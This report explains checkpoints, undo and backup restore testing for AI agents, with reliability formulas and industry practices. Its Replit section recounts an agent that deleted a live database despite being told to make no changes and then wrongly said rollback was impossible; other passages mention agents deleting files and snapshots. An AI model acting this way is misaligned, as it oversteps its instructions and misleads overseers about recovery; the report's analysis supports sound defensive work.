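A *checkpoint* is a restore point for an agent's own work. Restoring one usually involves the following steps:

1. The software saves the conversation and the state of certain files.
2. The agent continues, and the software records later changes to those files.
3. The user, or in some systems the agent, chooses an earlier checkpoint.
4. The software puts the old files back and removes the later part of the conversation.
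5. The agent continues from there.

Some tools can also save running programs, including the contents of their memory.

The table compares Claude Code's checkpoints with those of AgentRewind, a research system that saves an agent's whole working folder:

| What changed | Claude Code | AgentRewind |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Restored | Restored |
| Files changed with the agent's editing tools | Usually restored | Restored if they are in the working folder |
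| Files changed by a shell command | Not restored | Restored if they are in the working folder |
| The memory of a running program | Not restored | Not restored |
| E-mails, payments and other services | Not restored | Not restored |

Claude Code cannot undo changes made by shell commands. This is its most important gap, because agents use these commands to delete, move and overwrite files. A user can undo an edit to a line if the agent made it with its editing tool, but not if the agent made it with a command. Anthropic acknowledges this in its documentation and recommends Git for permanent history. The same limit applies to Anthropic's toolkit for developers who build their own agents.

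Claude Code's undo also misses most edits by *subagents*, helper agents that the main agent delegates work to, and normally misses changes from other sessions running at the same time. It skips linked files, which appear in more than one place on the disk, and shows a warning with the number skipped.

The retention limits are similar to those of other backups. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. When it discards an older checkpoint, it also deletes snapshot files that no remaining checkpoint uses, except the first snapshot of each file. A separate cleanup deletes all of a session's file snapshots, by default about 30 days after the session last saved one, though users can set a longer period. If a user tries to restore files after this cleanup, the command can fail with a message that no files were restored.

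Claude Code makes a checkpoint for each user prompt, not for each action, so an agent that works more independently leaves fewer checkpoints. If someone gives the agent one instruction in the evening and it works all night, the only checkpoint for that work is from before it began. Using that checkpoint to undo a mistake made at 05:00 also removes the good edits from the hours before.

*Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate ordinary programs through their windows and buttons, includes a screen that previews what a rollback would restore and marks the effects it cannot reverse. This would help most users, who are unlikely to know which tool made each change. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends describing an undo's consequences as well as its command. Reverting a file on a developer's computer does not withdraw a software release that already contains it.

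### What AgentRewind can repair

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent return to any earlier decision when it is stuck. The agent first writes a short note about what went wrong, and the software adds this note to the restored conversation.

The system was tested on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of 5 to 12 requirements. After each submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it had not met. A run failed if the same requirement came up five times in a row. With GPT-5.4, the share of completed tasks rose from 62.2% to 87.8%.

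In one task, an agent using a smaller model repaired a software library but then ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote six test files it had to preserve. Without AgentRewind, the agent created replacements whose contents did not match the originals. When it restarted from the beginning after each failure, it recovered the files but lost the repairs, and it still had not finished after 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, it returned to the moment before the harmful command, kept the repairs and met all ten requirements.

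The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewind | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Restores the conversation but not the files | 43.9% |
| Restores the files but not the conversation | 65.9% |
| Restores both, without the note | 51.2% |

Restoring only the conversation was worse than having no rewind at all. This is plausible because the agent then continues from a conversation that no longer matches the files. Claude Code users can end up in the same position if the agent made all its changes with shell commands, because the menu then offers to restore the conversation but not the code.

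An agent's notes can also be wrong after a rollback. For example, an agent may write that it has installed a program and then return to a point before the installation. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps lessons from the failed attempt separate from claims about the current state. The system also reviews the agent's progress at intervals, so it does not depend on the agent to notice that something is wrong. It raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points.

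AgentRewind's results are good evidence that an agent can use checkpoints to repair its own work, but they do not show that people can reverse the harm an agent causes. In the experiment, a checking program found the failure as soon as the agent submitted its work, and all the requirements concerned files or programs in a controlled environment. A company that discovers a mistaken deletion three weeks later needs a checkpoint that still exists and someone who can tell which one to use.

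### Outside actions that happen twice

Restoring an agent can cause new harm if it has already acted outside its own computer. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and then crashes. The software restores it to a checkpoint from before the payment. Its conversation no longer shows the payment, so the agent pays the invoice again.

Banks and other services can prevent duplicates by giving each request a reference number and ignoring a second request with the same number. This works for an ordinary program that repeats its request exactly. After a restore, however, an AI model may rewrite the request with a different number, which the bank treats as a separate payment. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports duplicate payments in all ten trials with a restored agent and in none of ten trials without a restore. The services were simulated and the trials were few, so the result shows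 that the problem can occur but doesn't establish how often.

Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks, which are software for building agents. None guaranteed that an outside action would happen only once, and users or developers of all 12 had reported related problems, such as repeated tool calls.

As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a record of the agent's outside actions and leaving that record unchanged during a restore. Before the restored agent acts again, a second AI model compares its request with the record. If the request means the same thing as an earlier one, the software returns the earlier result instead of repeating the action. They had not yet built this system, and the second model could make mistakes. AgentRewind solves part of the problem by reading the steps before the checkpoint from its log instead of running them again, but the agent may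 still repeat an action it took after the checkpoint.

### Compensating actions

When a checkpoint cannot reverse an action, software may be able to offset it. Many designs for this are based on *Sagas*, a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem about long database operations. A saga divides a long operation into short steps and gives each step a compensating action. For example, if a system books a flight and then a hotel but fails to book a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

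Undoing actions in reverse order matters when later steps depend on earlier ones. If an agent creates a folder and then puts a file in it, undoing those actions means removing the file before deleting the folder. The algorithm that Zhai and colleagues published works through the actions from earliest to latest, which could fail in such a case.

Their experiments show why offsetting a few steps can be better than starting again. In simulated tasks such as planning an event, a user changed the instructions partway through. One method found the first action that conflicted with the new instructions and continued from there, and another undid everything and restarted. The results were similar in quality, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, but the first method discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps and the restart discarded 11.41. Because the tools were simulated, the experiments do not show how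 often a real cancellation or refund would fail.

Kang and colleagues describe two systems that apply the saga idea to agents. SagaLLM (Chang and Geng, 2025) generates the compensating actions while it plans the work, and runs them in reverse order if a step fails. This is better than inventing them after an accident, but an error in a compensating action can go unnoticed until someone needs it. STRATUS (Chen and colleagues, 2026), which repairs faults in cloud systems, keeps a list of the commands it has run. A separate undo agent works backwards through the list if a measure of the fault's severity indicates that the repair should be undone. This measure could miss a repair that deletes data nobody is using, since the deletion would not make the service perform worse at the time.

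A compensating action can also harm other people's work. In one test by Waghmare and Sufi, the undo for an agent's Git commit removed the latest commit from the branch. When a colleague had added a commit in the meantime, the undo removed that one and left the agent's in place. In another test, an agent created a database table and someone added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state but erased the new row, so a test that checked only for the original state would have counted this as a success. In both tests, the undo was safe only if the software first checked whether anyone had made changes since the agent acted.

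Compensating actions also have undo windows. An airline may accept a cancellation until departure, and a shop may give refunds for 30 days. After these deadlines, a step that was compensable when the task began is irreversible, even if every backup is intact.

Some actions can never be usefully compensated. CoAgent labels tools that send outside e-mail or make payments as unrecoverable, and holds calls to them until the agents ahead in its working order have committed their work. Postponing such actions until the end of a task is sensible for single agents too, because a supervisor can then review the draft e-mails and payments together while everything else is still reversible.

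### The Replit case

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that offers coding tools and hosting. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives. When he asked about recovery, the agent said a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it worked, as he posted on X.

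If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the records by hand or waited until the restore point expired. A false assurance that undo is possible would be at least as harmful, because a supervisor might rely on it when approving a deletion. An agent may base its answer on general knowledge about databases or outdated documentation rather than a check of the existing backups.

Agents can also be right about how to recover data. The agent that deleted William Baude's lecture notes suggested restoring them from Dropbox, which worked. People, like Replit's agent, can mistakenly say that data is unrecoverable. Railway's first messages to PocketOS indicated that it could not recover the deleted database, but it later did.

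An agent's statement about whether an action can be undone is not evidence either way, though it may suggest where to look. After an accident, someone should stop the agent, place a hold on every restore point that might help, and try a restore in a separate environment. Before approving a risky action, a supervisor should check the backup system to see which restore points exist and when they expire, rather than rely on the agent's answer.

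## How often a restore must be tested, and what a passed test shows

A supervisor can't tell from a list of restore points whether any of them would load. A restore test shows whether a restore works on the day of the test, but the backup job may break the next morning. Engineers who maintain aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors have long had the same problem with other protective equipment, and their mathematics also works for backups.

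### Proof tests in industry

*Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), a report sponsored by the US Defense Department, sets out a method for deciding what maintenance complex equipment needs. Engineers who use such methods treat hidden failures separately. Efficient Plant's *Failure Finding* explains that only hidden failures need regular checks, because operators notice other failures anyway.

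The chemical industry looks for these faults with *proof tests*. According to *Proof Testing* (Green, 2016), a proof test should expose dangerous failures that the equipment's own diagnostics miss, so that staff can return the equipment to "as new" condition. The US nuclear industry calls much the same thing a surveillance test (Nuclear Engineering International). The process industry's safety standard, IEC 61511, requires companies to set the test interval by calculating the average probability that the device fails when needed (Risknowlogy, *How to decide the proof test frequency?*). For a backup, that probability is the average share of time that it is broken without anyone knowing.

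### How long a broken backup goes unnoticed

Suppose a backup job breaks at random, on average λ times a year. Staff run a test every τ years that always detects a fault, and they repair the job at once. At a time t after a passed test, the chance that the job has broken is 1 − e^(−λt). Averaging this over the whole interval gives

1 − (1 − e^(−λτ)) / (λτ)

PTC's *Modeling Lambda Tau Events*, a manual page for reliability software, gives the same formula. The result is close to λτ/2 when λτ is small, because a job that breaks at a random moment between two tests stays broken for half the interval on average.

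For a backup that breaks once in two years on average, λ is 0.5:

| Tests | Average share of time broken | Chance it is broken just before the next test |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 21% | 39% |
| Quarterly | 6% | 12% |
| Monthly | 2% | 4% |
| Weekly | 0.5% | 1% |
| Daily | 0.07% | 0.14% |

If nobody ever tests this backup, the chance that it is broken reaches 63% after two years and 92% after five.

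A company can also start from the risk it will accept. To keep the share of time that a backup is broken below 1%, it needs a test interval of about 2 × 0.01 / 0.5 years, or roughly two weeks. Each backup has to be tested at that interval. If a company has 50 databases and tests one each week in rotation, it tests each about once a year. At the same breakdown rate, about ten of the 50 backups are broken at any time.

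Instrumentation Tools' *Proof testing*, a forum post, gives a rule of thumb for equipment that is seldom needed: the test interval should be about a tenth of the time between failures, and also about a tenth of the time between occasions when the equipment is needed. For the backup in the table, a tenth of the time between failures is ten weeks. But if an agent's mistakes require a restore every two months, the rule calls for a test every six days. Giving an agent more work can therefore be a reason to test more often, even if the backup system hasn't changed.

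The formula leaves out repair time. If staff need a week to repair the job, the backup is unavailable for about another 1% of the time, far more than the 0.07% lost to undetected faults with daily tests. A known fault is less dangerous than a hidden one, because staff can postpone risky work.

### What a run of passed tests proves

The figure of one breakdown in two years is invented, and most companies probably don't know their own. A few passed tests tell them little. If each restore fails with probability p, independently of the others, n tests all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound on the failure rate:

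p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the true failure rate were above this bound, the chance of a perfect record would be less than 5%.

If a company passes 12 monthly restore tests in a row, the exact 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 22%, so its record is compatible with one restore in five failing. After 52 weekly successes the bound is 5.6%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 successes, or 25 years of monthly tests.

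For a job that breaks and stays broken until someone repairs it, the elapsed time matters more than the number of tests. If λ is the breakdown rate per year, the chance of no breakdown in T years is e^(−λT), so the upper bound on λ is 3/T. A company would need six years without a breakdown to support an assumed rate of one every two years. Testing more often doesn't shorten the six years, but it does limit how long each breakdown lasts. After a year of passed tests, the same reasoning gives an upper bound on the average share of time broken of about 12% with monthly tests and 0.4% with daily ones.

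These bounds apply only to restores like the ones tested. If staff always load last night's copy of the smallest database, a hundred successes are almost no evidence that a three-month-old copy of the largest will load. Choosing the database and the age of the copy at random makes the tests representative. Past tests also become less useful when the system changes. At GitLab, any successful tests from before the database upgrade would have been irrelevant afterwards. The formulas assume that breakdowns are equally likely at any time, but upgrades and changed permissions probably cause many of them. It therefore makes sense to test after every such change as well as on a schedule.

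### Checking a sample of the stored data

Reading back every byte of a large backup takes a long time, so some checks read only a random sample. If a fraction f of the blocks is damaged, a check of c random blocks finds at least one damaged block with probability

1 − (1 − f)^c

If 1% of a backup's blocks are damaged, checking 460 blocks at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one damaged block. The number needed is nearly the same for a petabyte as for a gigabyte.

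Sampling is poor at finding small amounts of damage. If one block in 1,000 is damaged, a check must read about 4,600 blocks to have a 99% chance of finding any damage. A two-terabyte database has about 500 million four-kilobyte blocks. If only one is damaged, a sample of 460 blocks has roughly a one in a million chance of including it, and that block may hold the rows the company needs.

### Asking a remote store for proof

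A company that stores backups with a provider may not want to download even a sample. The simplest alternative is for the company to calculate a code from the whole file and a secret key before uploading the file. Later, the company reveals the key and asks the provider for the code, which the provider can calculate only if it still has the file. But each check uses up a key and requires the provider to read the entire file.

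Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007), in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, found a cheaper method:

1. The client calculates a tag for each block with a secret key and uploads the blocks and tags. It can then delete its own copy of the file.
2. To run a check, the client sends the server a short challenge that selects random blocks.
3. The server combines those blocks and their tags into one short proof. This is possible because the tags of two blocks can be merged into a valid tag for their sum.
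4. The client verifies the proof with its key, without seeing the blocks.

The challenge and the reply are each slightly more than a kilobit, regardless of file size, and the client can repeat the check any number of times. In the longer version of the paper, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, checking a 64-megabyte file took about 0.4 seconds with sampling and 1.8 seconds without.

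Juels and Kaliski (2007), in *PORs*, set a more demanding goal, a *proof of retrievability*. Their client encrypts the file and hides random check blocks, called sentinels, among the encrypted blocks, so that the server can't tell them apart. To run a check, the client asks for the blocks at some of the sentinels' positions and compares them with the sentinels it put there. If the server has lost 20% of the file, each sentinel checked has a one in five chance of exposing the loss, so checking a few hundred makes detection practically certain.

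The client also adds an *error-correcting code*, redundant data that it can use to repair small amounts of damage. If the server corrupts three random bits, the check will probably miss them, but the client can still recover the whole file. Damage too large to repair is large enough for the check to detect. The file grows by about 15%, and the client can run only a limited number of checks before it uses up the sentinels.

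The two methods differ mainly in what a passed check guarantees. Basic provable data possession confirms that the server has the sampled blocks, whereas a proof of retrievability means that the client could rebuild the entire file from the server's answers. *Proof of Replication*, a paper from the storage network Filecoin, points out that a server could pass possession checks and still hold the data hostage. Juels and Kaliski acknowledge that a server can also pass their retrievability check and then refuse to return the file, so their guarantee holds only if the server keeps behaving as it did during the check. Ateniese and colleagues later narrowed the gap between the methods by adding error-correcting codes to provable data possession.

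Either method helps expose a provider that is hiding data loss, but both confirm only that the provider still has what the client uploaded. GitLab's test copy, which lacked webhooks, would have passed, and so would an encrypted backup whose owner has lost the key. A basic possession proof also doesn't confirm that the provider keeps all three copies a customer has paid for, since the provider could answer every challenge from one copy. These checks can run daily between full restore tests, but they can't replace the full tests.

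### Why a second copy needs checking

Storing two copies helps much less than people expect if nobody checks them. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, by Baker, Shah and colleagues, models this for data on two disks. Some faults, such as a disk that stops working, are visible at once, but *latent* faults go unnoticed until someone reads the data. These can include accidental deletion and lost encryption keys.

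Their example assumes a visible fault every 160 years on average and a latent one every 32 years. The two copies can repair each other as long as someone finds the first fault before the second copy fails. If latent faults are the more common kind, the mean time until the data is lost is approximately

α × (time between latent faults)² / (detection time + repair time)

where α is 1 if faults are independent and smaller if one fault makes another more likely. Halving the detection time almost doubles the expected life of the data, because detection takes so much longer than repair. The results for different conditions were:

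| Condition | Mean time to data loss | Chance of loss within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32 years | 79% |
| Three checks a year | 6,129 years | 0.8% |
| Three checks a year, correlated faults (α = 0.1) | 613 years | 7.8% |

In the model, data that is never checked lasts on average no longer than the time to the first latent fault, so the second copy adds nothing. This is somewhat of an underestimate, because the model counts the data as lost at the first latent fault, even though the other copy might last for years more. The figure of 6,129 years is too high because the approximation ignores visible faults; the full formula gives about 5,100 years. Even with both corrections, three checks a year make a very large difference.

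Baker and colleagues also found that extra copies help little if their faults are correlated. In their example, each extra copy would multiply the expected life of the data by about four million if faults were independent, but by only ten under the strongest correlation they consider. They estimate that the correlation factor, α, could lie anywhere between about two in a million and 1, so nobody should take a calculated lifetime of thousands of years literally.

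The advice to check often is hardest to follow for offline copies. Someone has to fetch a tape, load it and return it, and both the handling and the reading can damage it. This makes an offline tape one of the hardest backups to test, even though it is one of the safest places for a backup that an agent must not reach.

### Faults that the test cannot find

All these calculations assume that a test finds every fault of the kind it looks for. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call the equivalent assumption in industrial safety "overly optimistic for many applications", because a realistic test is often impractical or dangerous. A test's *coverage* is the share of faults it can find. Valve Magazine (2017) puts coverage at about 70% for a test that only confirms that a valve can move through its full range, and lower if the valve must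 also shut tightly. A restore test that checks only whether the database starts can also miss faults. There seems to be no comparable figure for backups.

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, point out that a fault the test can't find may stay hidden for the system's whole life, unless someone needs the system or renews it completely. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* therefore splits the calculation in two. With coverage C and a system lifetime L, the average share of time broken is approximately

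½ × C × λ × τ + ½ × (1 − C) × λ × L

Only the part before the plus sign becomes smaller with more frequent tests. For a backup that breaks once in two years, and that nobody rebuilds or uses in an emergency for five years, the exact version of the formula gives:

| Coverage | Monthly tests | Daily tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 0.07% |
| 90% | 13% | 12% |
| 70% | 31% | 30% |

At 90% coverage, switching from monthly to daily tests achieves almost nothing. The company would do better to keep the monthly test and make it more thorough.

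An invented example from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, has the same pattern. A safety valve that staff can test fully only every four years has a 3.2% chance of failing when needed. Adding a partial test every three months reduces this only to 1.5%, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from faults the partial test can't find.

A test can also cause faults. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the test itself can introduce defects, and staff can reconnect equipment wrongly afterwards or test the wrong component. With backups, someone might pause the nightly job to run a restore and forget to restart it, or load an old copy over the live database.

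### Faults that arrive together

Two backup jobs are more likely to be broken at the same time if a single cause can stop both. If each job breaks once in two years and staff test both every month, both are broken about 0.06% of the time, provided the breakdowns are independent. But if one breakdown in ten stops both jobs, for example because a password they share has expired, Yokogawa's formula for paired equipment gives about 0.26%, more than four times as much.

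The calculations also assume that people need the backup at a random moment, unrelated to its condition. In practice, the event that destroys the data may also make the backup unusable. Baker and colleagues describe a New York data centre that was destroyed in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its work switched correctly to a second centre across the river, as it would have in a test the day before, but the second centre eventually stopped because staff couldn't get through the chaos in the streets to run it.

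Let s be the chance that the event that destroys the data also destroys the backup, the problem of shared fate. If U is the average share of time that the backup is broken for other reasons, the chance that a restore fails when the company needs it is

s + (1 − s) × U

In the Daejeon fire, 237 of 709 systems had their backups in the same server room, so s was at least a third for that event. For an agent whose token can delete both the database and its backups, s depends on how many of its possible mistakes would delete both. Successful restores can't be used to estimate s, however many there are, because a restore test doesn't attempt the deletion.

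If s is 5%, a restore has about a 7% chance of failing when needed, even if the company runs perfect monthly tests. Daily tests reduce this only to 5.1%. If the company instead moves the backups to an account the agent can't reach, and so reduces s to 0.5%, the chance falls to 2.5% even with monthly tests.

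## Methods for checking continuously that a restore would work

A restore test can pass every night while an agent still has permission to delete the database and its backups. Other checks cover what a restore test leaves out, and some need so few resources that they can run every few minutes. The table lists them from the least demanding to the most thorough.

| Check | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|
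| Compare the live resources with the restore points | A new database that nobody backs up | Backups that exist but are empty |
| Raise an alarm if no success signal arrives | A job that has stopped running | A job that copies the wrong data |
| Watch retention settings and the age of the oldest copy | A shortened undo window | Copies that won't load |
| Recalculate checksums | Data that changed in storage | Data that was already wrong when the job copied it |
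| Restore into an isolated copy | Lost keys, missing files, incompatible versions | Missing rows |
| Test the restored content | Missing, outdated or inconsistent data | Actions that destroy the backup |
| Rehearse the undo | Shared fate, mistakes in the undo procedure | Effects outside the copied system |

Google advises engineers to rely only on a full end-to-end restore, because any part of a recovery can break, even shortly after a successful one. Only a full restore proves that recovery works, but quicker checks are still worth running because they can find common faults within minutes, and a restore test cannot include a database that has no backup.

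### Checks that don't load the backup

A program can list every live database, disk and file store and check that each has a recent restore point. In an example from Microsoft's *Backup and Recovery*, a retailer's audit found 50 production servers without protection. The list should come from the cloud provider, because a list that staff keep by hand may omit a new database that the backup job also misses. Google Cloud's *Backup and DR release notes* announce a summary of unprotected resources across an organisation in May 2026. Since November, the service can automatically assign a backup plan to servers and disks with a chosen label, but a server that an agent creates without the label still has no backup.

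Google recommends an alarm that goes off when a job's regular success signal fails to arrive. The signal is more useful if it includes facts about the backup. Berjak, in *MySQL Backup and Restore at Facebook Scale*, advises engineers to verify the backup's size, monitor how far backups lag behind, and look for gaps in the saved transactions, because staff can't reliably replay the log beyond a gap.

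Microsoft recommends alerts for when retention periods change or soft delete is switched off. These alerts are more important now that agents can manage backups directly. Since July 2026, customers have been able to let assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT create backup plans and manage backup stores in Google Cloud's backup service.

If a rule keeps only the last five backups, an agent that makes extra backups shortens the undo window without changing any settings. An alert on settings changes will not detect this, so a program should also check the date of the oldest restore point. If the policy is to keep backups for 30 days and the oldest backup of an established database is six days old, older backups have been lost and someone needs to find out why.

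A *checksum* is a code calculated from a file's contents. If the code no longer matches the one saved with the backup, the stored data has changed. A matching checksum does not show that anyone can decrypt the file. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* suggests testing this by fetching a random sample of backup files, decrypting them and comparing them with the originals. This works best for files that never change, such as scanned letters. The check has also become easier for customers of Amazon's S3 storage. Classmethod's *I Tried Direct Access to Backup Data* (2026) describes a feature added on 6 August that reads a single file directly from a backup, which used to require a restore job.

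### Restoring backups automatically

Few people will restore a database by hand every day, so large companies have automated the work. Facebook's *Continuous MySQL backup validation* (2016) describes a system that looks for new backups and restores each one in five stages:

1. Select the backup.
2. Download it.
3. Load it into a database.
4. Run basic checks on the loaded data.
5. Replay later changes from the log, if required.

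If a stage fails, the job stops and records which stage it was. The hardest part was choosing the right logs to replay. A backup may come from a replica while the logs come from the main server, so comparing times is unreliable. Facebook instead gives every transaction a unique identifier and uses it to determine which transactions the backup lacks. The checks run before the replay, so they can't find damage that the replay introduces. Running them again afterwards would solve this.

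A database provider quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *Validated backup via restore replay* tests each backup by using it to make the next one. The software restores the previous backup, applies the latest changes and saves the result as the new backup. If the old backup won't load, the process fails and the provider makes a fresh one. This tests every backup efficiently, but a wrong value that loads without an error could pass from one backup to the next. An occasional full copy of the live database would prevent that.

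GitLab has automated its restore tests since the outage of 2017. Every day, it restores its main databases to a chosen moment on a new server and runs queries on them. Every hour, it restores a randomly selected disk of code repositories and looks for recent commits. Random selection can leave some disks untested for a long time. If there were 100 disks, a given one would have an 18% chance of going a week without a test. Working through a shuffled list would test each disk about every four days.

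GitLab does not run these tests on its object storage, a service that holds large numbers of separate files, because versioning and soft delete already protect it. This is a weak reason, because both protections depend on settings that someone can change or may never have switched on, as happened with GitLab's disk snapshots in 2017. Deleting a test file and recovering it would be a quick way to check that the protections work.

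Uber used to rely on unchecked scripts and outdated instructions, and it did not know how long some databases would take to restore. It now restores two kinds of database on temporary servers. The first kind is test databases with known contents, which it compares with the original byte by byte after restoring them. The second is randomly chosen production databases, which reveal problems of size and complexity that a test database may not have. Uber has no known contents to compare these with, so it checks only the integrity of the backup.

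### Testing what the restored copy contains

After losing the DataTalks.Club database, alexeyondata built a nightly restore test. AWS backs up the database at 02:00. At about 03:00, a program creates a new database from the backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. A second program runs a simple query, such as counting the rows in the email table, and then stops the new database. The owner pays only for storage while this copy is stopped, and can start it if the live database fails. The next night, a new copy replaces it.

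The query shows that the database starts and that one table is readable. But it would still succeed if that table were empty, because zero is a valid count, or if the table that stores course answers were missing. The test always uses the latest backup, so it provides no evidence about older ones.

A better check compares the copy with what it ought to contain. For the invented company that sells subscriptions, a program could confirm that:

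- the copy has every table that the live database had at the time of the backup
- the number of cancellations has not fallen since the previous night, apart from recorded deletions
- the newest cancellation is as recent as the backup should make it
- last year's payments add up to a total saved when the accounts closed
- every cancellation points to a scanned letter that the program can open in the restored file store
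- a test customer whom staff added yesterday is there, with the right address.

Last year's total is useful because those payments should never change. Google uses a similar idea for very large data stores. Once part of the data can no longer change, engineers verify it and then make copies of it for recovery.

Staff should also run the check on a deliberately damaged copy to confirm that it reports a failure. The sample program in AWS's *Restore testing validation* reports every restore as "SUCCESSFUL" until the customer writes the actual check.

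Similar checks should run on the live data too, so that staff find damage before the last clean copy expires. Google calls these checks validators, and each of Gmail's has found real problems. Most run daily, but Google splits the largest into 10 to 14 parts and runs one part a day. A fault that one of these parts would catch can go unnoticed for up to two weeks, much longer than the 24 hours that Gmail's developers expect.

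Google Drive has a validator that compares file contents with folder listings. Developers extended it to repair mismatches automatically, and in 2013 this turned a potential emergency into a fault that engineers could fix after the weekend. Automatic repair changes live data, though, so it should save a restore point first.

### Rehearsing the undo itself

None of the checks so far would have warned the owner of DataTalks.Club in February, because the snapshots were there until the agent's command deleted them. To find such a fault in advance, someone has to carry out a harmful action on a copy of the system and try to reverse it:

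1. Build a disposable copy of the system in a separate account. Set up its backups in the same way as the real ones, and cut off its access to outside services.
2. Record its state, including the contents of each table and a checksum for every file.
3. Carry out the action with the same permissions as the agent has in the real system. For example, delete the table of cancellations.
4. Make an unrelated change, such as adding an order.
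5. Undo the action, following the instructions that staff would use and relying only on restore points that still exist.
6. Compare the result with the recorded state. Everything should match except the new order, which should still be there.

The unrelated change shows whether the undo erases other people's work, as it did in Waghmare and Sufi's tests. The comparison also has to ignore a few values, such as login times, that change with every restore. Each exception could hide a real fault, so the list should be short.

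Staff should repeat the rehearsal for each way the agent could cause the damage. Recovering one deleted table, for example, doesn't show whether the backups would survive deletion of the whole database. The rehearsal's settings and permissions must match the real ones. A rehearsal that left the snapshots alone would have missed the danger at DataTalks.Club, and one that used a token limited to the test environment would have missed the danger at PocketOS. Staff must use the separate account because a rehearsal with full permissions in the real account could cause the accident it is meant to prevent.

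Uber's tests with known data come close to this procedure, but Uber does not describe any harmful action before the restore. NIST's catalogue includes "self-challenge", which means deliberately disrupting a system using methods each organisation chooses, such as disabling components or altering permissions.

An undo that works straight after the action may fail a week later because the restore point has expired. A company can test a two-week undo window with a small daily routine. Each day, a program adds a marked record to the live database and deletes it the following day, after the nightly backup has copied it. Two weeks later, another program tries to restore the record from that backup. If anything has shortened the window to less than two weeks, the restore fails. This tests only the deletion of one record, so the company still needs to rehearse larger losses occasionally.

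### Practising with staff

Staff also learn from rehearsals how long a recovery will take. Late on Sunday, 27 February 2011, Google's engineers learned that Gmail had lost more user data than its internal copies could restore, so they turned to tape backups. Google had never used tape to restore live customer data on a large scale, but staff had simulated such losses many times. They estimated how long the work would take, recovered more than 99% of the data before the estimated time and restored all the accounts within several hours of the estimate.

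A restore can take too long even when its duration was estimated accurately. Google cites the incident as evidence that four days without data may be too long, and now uses 24 hours as a starting point when setting the limit. Estimates can also be wrong despite practice. The unusually large Google Music recovery took longer than estimated despite a recent disaster exercise, so estimates are probably most reliable for restores of a size that staff have already tried.

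GitLab simulates incidents every quarter in exercises it calls Game Days. Staff measure recovery time and data loss, and compare both with the company's targets.

### What cloud providers test for their customers

AWS introduced managed restore tests in November 2023 (AWS 2023) and extended them to seven more regions in July 2026. According to AWS's *Restore testing*, the customer sets a schedule and chooses whether to test the latest backup of each resource or a random one. The service restores the backup, measures how long this takes and then deletes the restored copy. Testing random backups gives better evidence about older ones, but the service can only select backups up to a year old, so a company that keeps backups for seven years has to test the older ones itself.

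The service also leaves out any resource that has no eligible backup. A customer with 50 databases could therefore see 49 successful tests and no failures, although the fiftieth has no backup. Customers should compare the results with their full list of databases.

Checking the restored content is optional, and customers have to write the check themselves. AWS's *Restore testing validation* suggests, for example, sending a request to a restored server to see whether it responds, which would not reveal missing rows. AWS acknowledges in a post on its storage blog that setting up the tests is only part of the work.

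Google Cloud's release notes from March to November 2026 list ways to monitor restores that customers start, but no scheduled restore tests. Customers have to build their own. Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from data loss* advises them to test the entire application with the restored data, and to judge the result by data integrity, recovery time and how much recent data was lost.

Microsoft offers drills that simulate the loss of a zone (a separate part of a cloud region) and check whether the service switches to another zone. They help prepare for a power failure or a fire, but they don't test whether anyone can reverse a deletion.

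### What the rules require

NIST's catalogue includes requirements to test backups for reliability, restore selected functions from a sample of the backup data, and carry out a full recovery as part of testing the contingency plan. An update in August 2025 left these requirements unchanged. NIST lets each organisation decide how often to test, but FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, sets a minimum of one backup test a year, according to Cloudaware's *CP-9(1) Testing for Reliability and Integrity (M)(H)*.

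The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), known as DORA, covers the computer systems of banks and other financial firms. Its article on backups, reproduced in Advisera's *Backup policies and procedures, restoration and recovery procedures and methods*, requires firms to test their backup and restore procedures "periodically". A supplementary regulation, reproduced in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*, requires firms that follow a simplified set of rules to test these procedures at least once a year, or after every major change to the continuity plan.

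DORA requires more than a simple count query. According to The Art of Service's *Backup policies and procedures, restoration and recovery*, it requires restoring onto systems separate from the original, and checking and reconciling the data after a recovery.

These rules require tests too rarely. A firm can pass its annual test in January, have its backup job break in February and still meet a yearly minimum. If backups break once every two years on average, annual tests leave them broken about 21% of the time, compared with 6% for the quarterly tests Microsoft recommends for critical systems and 0.07% for daily tests. The tests also don't require anyone to carry out a harmful action first, so a firm could comply without learning that one command deletes both its data and its backups.

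### Cost, private data and ignored alarms

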